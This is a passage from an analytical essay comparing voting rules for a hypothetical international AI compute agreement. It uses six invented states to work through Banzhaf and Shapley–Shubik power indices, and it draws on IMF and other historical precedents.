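With a threshold of 7, A and B can impose a change on C and D. Also requiring at least three states to agree prevents this and leaves four groups that can pass a change. Raising the threshold to 8 prevents it too, but leaves only three such groups and gives B a veto.

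This reply works well when the aim is to protect small members from large ones. It helps less when the largest member is the likely source of deadlock, as A's veto under all three rules suggests. With 72 per cent of the compute, the United States could block any change under most compute tests, however many states supported it. Members worried about an American veto would do better to change the second count, or set a very low compute threshold, than to adjust the number of states required.

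## Six states and one rule change: the voting rules compared in numbers

This invented example compares the voting rules by applying each one to the same proposals. Six states, A to F, belong to a chip agreement. Their shares are illustrative, but A, like the United States, has most of the compute and a much smaller share of the economy.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 70% | 15% | 8% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
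| Economic votes | 30% | 24% | 22% | 4% | 14% | 6% |

D is a small country with large data centres, and E has a sizeable economy but hardly any chips.

Suppose one proposal would tighten the limit on training runs, and only A opposes it. Another would loosen the limit, and only A, B and C support it. The table shows the result for each proposal under five rules, the last of which is a double majority.

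| Rule | Tightening (all except A sign) | Loosening (A, B and C sign) |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each, four of six needed | Passes with 5 | Fails with 3 |
| Compute, over 50% needed | Fails with 30% | Passes with 93% |
| Compute, at least 85% needed | Fails with 30% | Passes with 93% |
| Economic votes, at least 70% needed | Passes with exactly 70% | Passes with 76% |
| Four states with over half the compute | Fails: 5 states, but 30% of compute | Fails: 93% of compute, but 3 states |

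A gets the result it wants on both proposals under the two compute rules and on neither under equal votes. Both proposals pass under the economic rule, so whichever coalition forms can change the limit. Both fail under the double majority, so the old ruleset stays in force until it expires.

### Measuring voting power

Each of the six states can sign or not sign, so there are 2⁶, or 64, possible combinations of signatures. The *Banzhaf index* takes all of them into account. A *winning coalition* is a group of states whose signatures are enough to pass a change. A member is *critical* to a winning coalition if the change would fail without its signature. If *ηᵢ* is the number of coalitions to which member *i* is critical, its Banzhaf share is

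*βᵢ* = *ηᵢ* / (*η*₁ + *η*₂ + … + *ηₙ*)

This is the member's share of all the cases in which a state's withdrawal would turn a winning coalition into a losing one.

Lionel Penrose devised the underlying measure in the 1946 paper that proposed square-root weights for the UN. Other researchers largely forgot it, according to *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004), and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 while criticising weighted votes in local government. On the board of Nassau County, New York, six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a proposal needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass it, and no group could pass it without at least two of them. The member with 21 votes, or 18 per cent of the total, could therefore never change a result. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), a New York court cited Banzhaf's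 article and warned that votes in proportion to population could have hidden defects.

Under the rule requiring 85 per cent of the compute, every winning coalition includes A, because the other five states together have only 30 per cent. A needs another 15 percentage points, which it can get from B alone or from C, D, E and F together.

If A and B both sign, the change passes whatever the other four do. Each of those four can sign or not, which gives 2⁴, or 16, winning coalitions. If B doesn't sign, the only winning coalition is A, C, D, E and F, which brings the total to 17.

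A is critical to all 17. B is critical to 15 of the 16 that include it. The exception is the coalition of all six, which would still have exactly 85 per cent without B. C, D, E and F are each critical only to the single coalition that excludes B. The total is 17 + 15 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 36, so A's share is 17/36 (47.2 per cent), B's is 15/36 (41.7 per cent), and each of the others has 1/36 (2.8 per cent).

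The same method gives these Banzhaf shares, in per cent, for all five rules:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | F | Winning coalitions out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, four of six | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 22 |
| Compute, over 50% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Compute, at least 85% | 47.2 | 41.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 17 |
| Economic, at least 70% | 29.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 6.8 | 15.9 | 6.8 | 15 |
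| Four states, over half the compute | 34.8 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 16 |

### What the weights hide

Under the 85 per cent rule, C has eight times as much compute as F but no more voting power. C's signature matters only when B refuses and D, E and F all sign, and in that case F's signature matters just as much. C might spend billions on chips to raise its share of compute from 1 per cent to 8 per cent without gaining any voting power.

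A small change in the count could also remove the little power these four states have. If one point moved from E to B, then C, D, E and F would have 14 points between them, one too few to replace B. A and B could then pass any change together, and no other state's signature would matter. C, D and F would lose all their power even though their own compute had not changed.

Under the double majority, B and F have equal power even though B has 15 times as much compute. The compute test is met only when A votes in favour, and A's vote is always enough to meet it, so the rule amounts to requiring A and any three other states.

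Economic votes come closest to giving each state power in proportion to its weight, but D, with 4 per cent of the votes, has the same power as F, with 6 per cent.

### Moving the threshold

The next table keeps the compute shares fixed and changes only the threshold. It gives the Banzhaf shares in per cent.

| Compute needed | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
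| 71% | 86.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 75% | 70.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 50.0 | 26.2 | 11.9 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 47.2 | 41.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 86% | 44.1 | 44.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

At a threshold of 71 per cent, A needs one other state's signature, and F's counts as much as B's. At 75 per cent, E and F lose all their power because A needs 5 more points and they have only 2 between them. C does best at 80 per cent, while B would push for 86, which gives it a veto. A government that negotiates a higher weight could easily lose the benefit by accepting a threshold that another state prefers.

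None of these thresholds changes the outcome of either proposal. States with only 30 per cent of the compute support the tightening, and the loosening would fail only if the threshold rose above 93 per cent. Under the economic rule, however, the tightening passes with exactly 70 per cent, so raising the threshold to 71 per cent would defeat it and give A a veto.

That one-point rise in the threshold also shows how Banzhaf shares can mislead. A is critical to 13 coalitions under both thresholds, and its share rises from 29.5 to 34.2 per cent only because the other states' total falls from 31 to 25. Felsenthal and Machover call it an error to conclude from a higher share that a member has become more powerful, and admit they have made it themselves.

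In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed separate measures that describe the change better. A member's *power to prevent action* is the fraction of winning coalitions that would lose if it left. For A this rises from 13 out of 15 to 13 out of 13. Its *power to initiate action* is the fraction of losing coalitions that would win if it joined. For A this falls slightly, from 13 out of 49 to 13 out of 51. The members' collective *power to act*, the fraction of all possible coalitions that can pass a change, falls from 15 out of 64 to 13 out of 64. A can now block any change, but passing one has become slightly harder for every member, including A.

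The IMF has the same trade-off on a larger scale. Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, calculated Banzhaf shares from its members' votes in 1999. The United States had 17.55 per cent of the votes, which gave it 25.4 per cent of the power under simple majority but only 3.6 per cent when decisions needed 85 per cent of the votes, almost the same as Japan. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, used newer votes and found an American share of 23.26 per cent under simple majority and 2.91 per cent at 85 per cent, where it equalled the shares of Japan, China and Germany.

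John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side in the negotiations that created the IMF, saw this problem in 1943. The Americans wanted a four-fifths majority for major decisions, which would give them a veto. Keynes argued that this would limit their power to get changes they wanted as much as it increased their power to block changes they opposed. Leech agrees and recommends a simple majority for all decisions, partly because it would increase American influence. That advice suits a government that wants change, but a compute holder that already had a permissive ruleset might reasonably give up some power to initiate changes in return for a veto.

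Petróczy suggests choosing the threshold that brings each member's voting power as close as possible to its voting weight. For the IMF, that threshold is 58 or 60 per cent, depending on how one measures the mismatch. Among the compute thresholds in the table above, 75 per cent comes closest for the six states. It gives A 70 per cent of the power, exactly its share of the compute, but gives E and F none.

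The gaps between weight and power would probably be smaller among 190 states than among six, at least under some rules. Penrose argued that, under simple majority, the ratio between two members' power approaches the ratio between their votes as membership grows. *L S Penrose's limit theorem* (2005) tested this by simulation and found support for it with the Banzhaf index at a 50 per cent threshold, but not at other thresholds. A larger membership also wouldn't help the other members if one state kept most of the compute.

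### A second index

The main alternative to the Banzhaf index is the *Shapley–Shubik index*. It assumes that members sign one after another, and measures each member's power as the share of all possible signing orders in which its signature completes a winning coalition. Under the double majority, A completes the coalition whenever it signs fourth, fifth or sixth, which is half of all orders. A's share is therefore 50 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent on the Banzhaf index, and each other state's share is 10 per cent.

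Felsenthal and Machover explain that the Banzhaf index treats power as influence over whether a proposal passes, while the Shapley–Shubik index treats it as a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. A training limit affects everyone whether or not they voted for it, so the Banzhaf index seems the better fit. But if a large holder offered chips or money for signatures, there would be a prize to divide, and the Shapley–Shubik index might better suggest what each state could get.

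Neither index handles vetoes entirely well. In *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) set out five conditions that a sensible measure should satisfy when some members have a veto. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure fails four and the Shapley–Shubik index fails two. Abizadeh and Vetta's own measure satisfies all five. State A has a veto under three of the five rules compared here, so its exact percentages under those rules deserve less trust than the fact that nothing can pass without it.

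### States do not toss coins

The Banzhaf index treats all 64 combinations as equally likely, as if each state tossed a coin to decide whether to sign. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested this assumption on American and European elections and rejected it, because large electorates produced close results less often than coin tosses would. Governments would hardly vote at random on AI limits either. By Leech's figures, if IMF members tossed coins, a proposal would reach 85 per cent of the votes about once in 80,000 attempts, yet in 2023 they approved a quota increase with almost 93 per cent.

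The assumption matters most for a state whose position everyone can predict. Suppose A always opposes tightening the limit. Under the double majority, the other five states together have 65 per cent of the Banzhaf power, but all of it comes from coalitions that include A, so they have no power on a vote to tighten the limit. Under equal votes, any four of them could still pass the change, while the economic rule would require all five to sign.

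Alliances also change how power is shared. If B and C always vote together under the economic rule, they act as a single member with 46 per cent of the votes and a veto. Their joint share of the power rises from 40.9 to 47.4 per cent, while E's falls from 15.9 to 5.3, even though E still has 14 per cent of the votes. E therefore has reason to find out which other members are likely to vote together before it accepts this rule.

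Some researchers have tried to include such ties in the measure. Reynaud, Thimann and Gatarek (2007), in *Proximity and Linkages among Coalition Participants*, object that the Banzhaf index treats voters as symmetric, and they propose another measure for the IMF. Petróczy describes work by Aleskerov and colleagues that added regional and economic ties between members. With those ties included, the group of countries that the Netherlands represented on the IMF's Board came out more powerful than the United States at the 85 per cent threshold. These measures may be more realistic, but they depend on judging which governments are close, and those ties may not last as long as a voting rule.

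For that reason, Leech defends the simpler indices as tools for designing institutions. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis had complained that indices which ignore governments' preferences explain nothing about how the EU makes decisions, and Leech replied that the indices aren't meant to predict behaviour. This is a fair defence if negotiators use them to find states with no power or an unexpected veto, but it would not justify telling a government that it will win 20.5 per cent of future arguments.

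A state with few votes can have a lot of leverage on a particular proposal. When every state except A supports the tightening under the economic rule, they have exactly the 70 per cent they need. D's support is then as necessary as B's, even though D has only 4 per cent of the votes, and D could ask for cheap computing or a change to the text in return. The index gives D 6.8 per cent, but this is an average over every possible coalition, so it doesn't show D's leverage in this one.

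The indices also don't measure the power to set the agenda. Under equal votes, A has one-sixth of the voting power and cannot stop the tightening. But if only A could put updates to a vote, it could decline to propose one, or propose a much smaller reduction in the limit, which the others might accept as better than nothing. A rule about who may propose updates could matter more to A than several percentage points of votes.

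How a rule distributes power does not show whether it leads to good decisions. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø 2026) compared voting rules for an imaginary alliance of four states that must decide whether to retaliate after an apparent attack. Equal votes were best at separating real attacks from false alarms, votes weighted by members' capabilities were a close second, and letting one member decide was worst.

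The six states could benefit in the same way. Suppose each independently has an 80 per cent chance of judging correctly whether a new limit is needed. If A decides alone, it rejects a fifth of the limits that are needed and imposes a fifth of those that are not. If adopting a limit takes the votes of any four states, they adopt about 90 per cent of the needed limits and under 2 per cent of the unneeded ones. But governments that share intelligence or consult the same AI experts will often make the same mistakes. Aambø accepts that independent judgements are highly unlikely in practice, so the advantage of asking more states would be smaller than these figures suggest.
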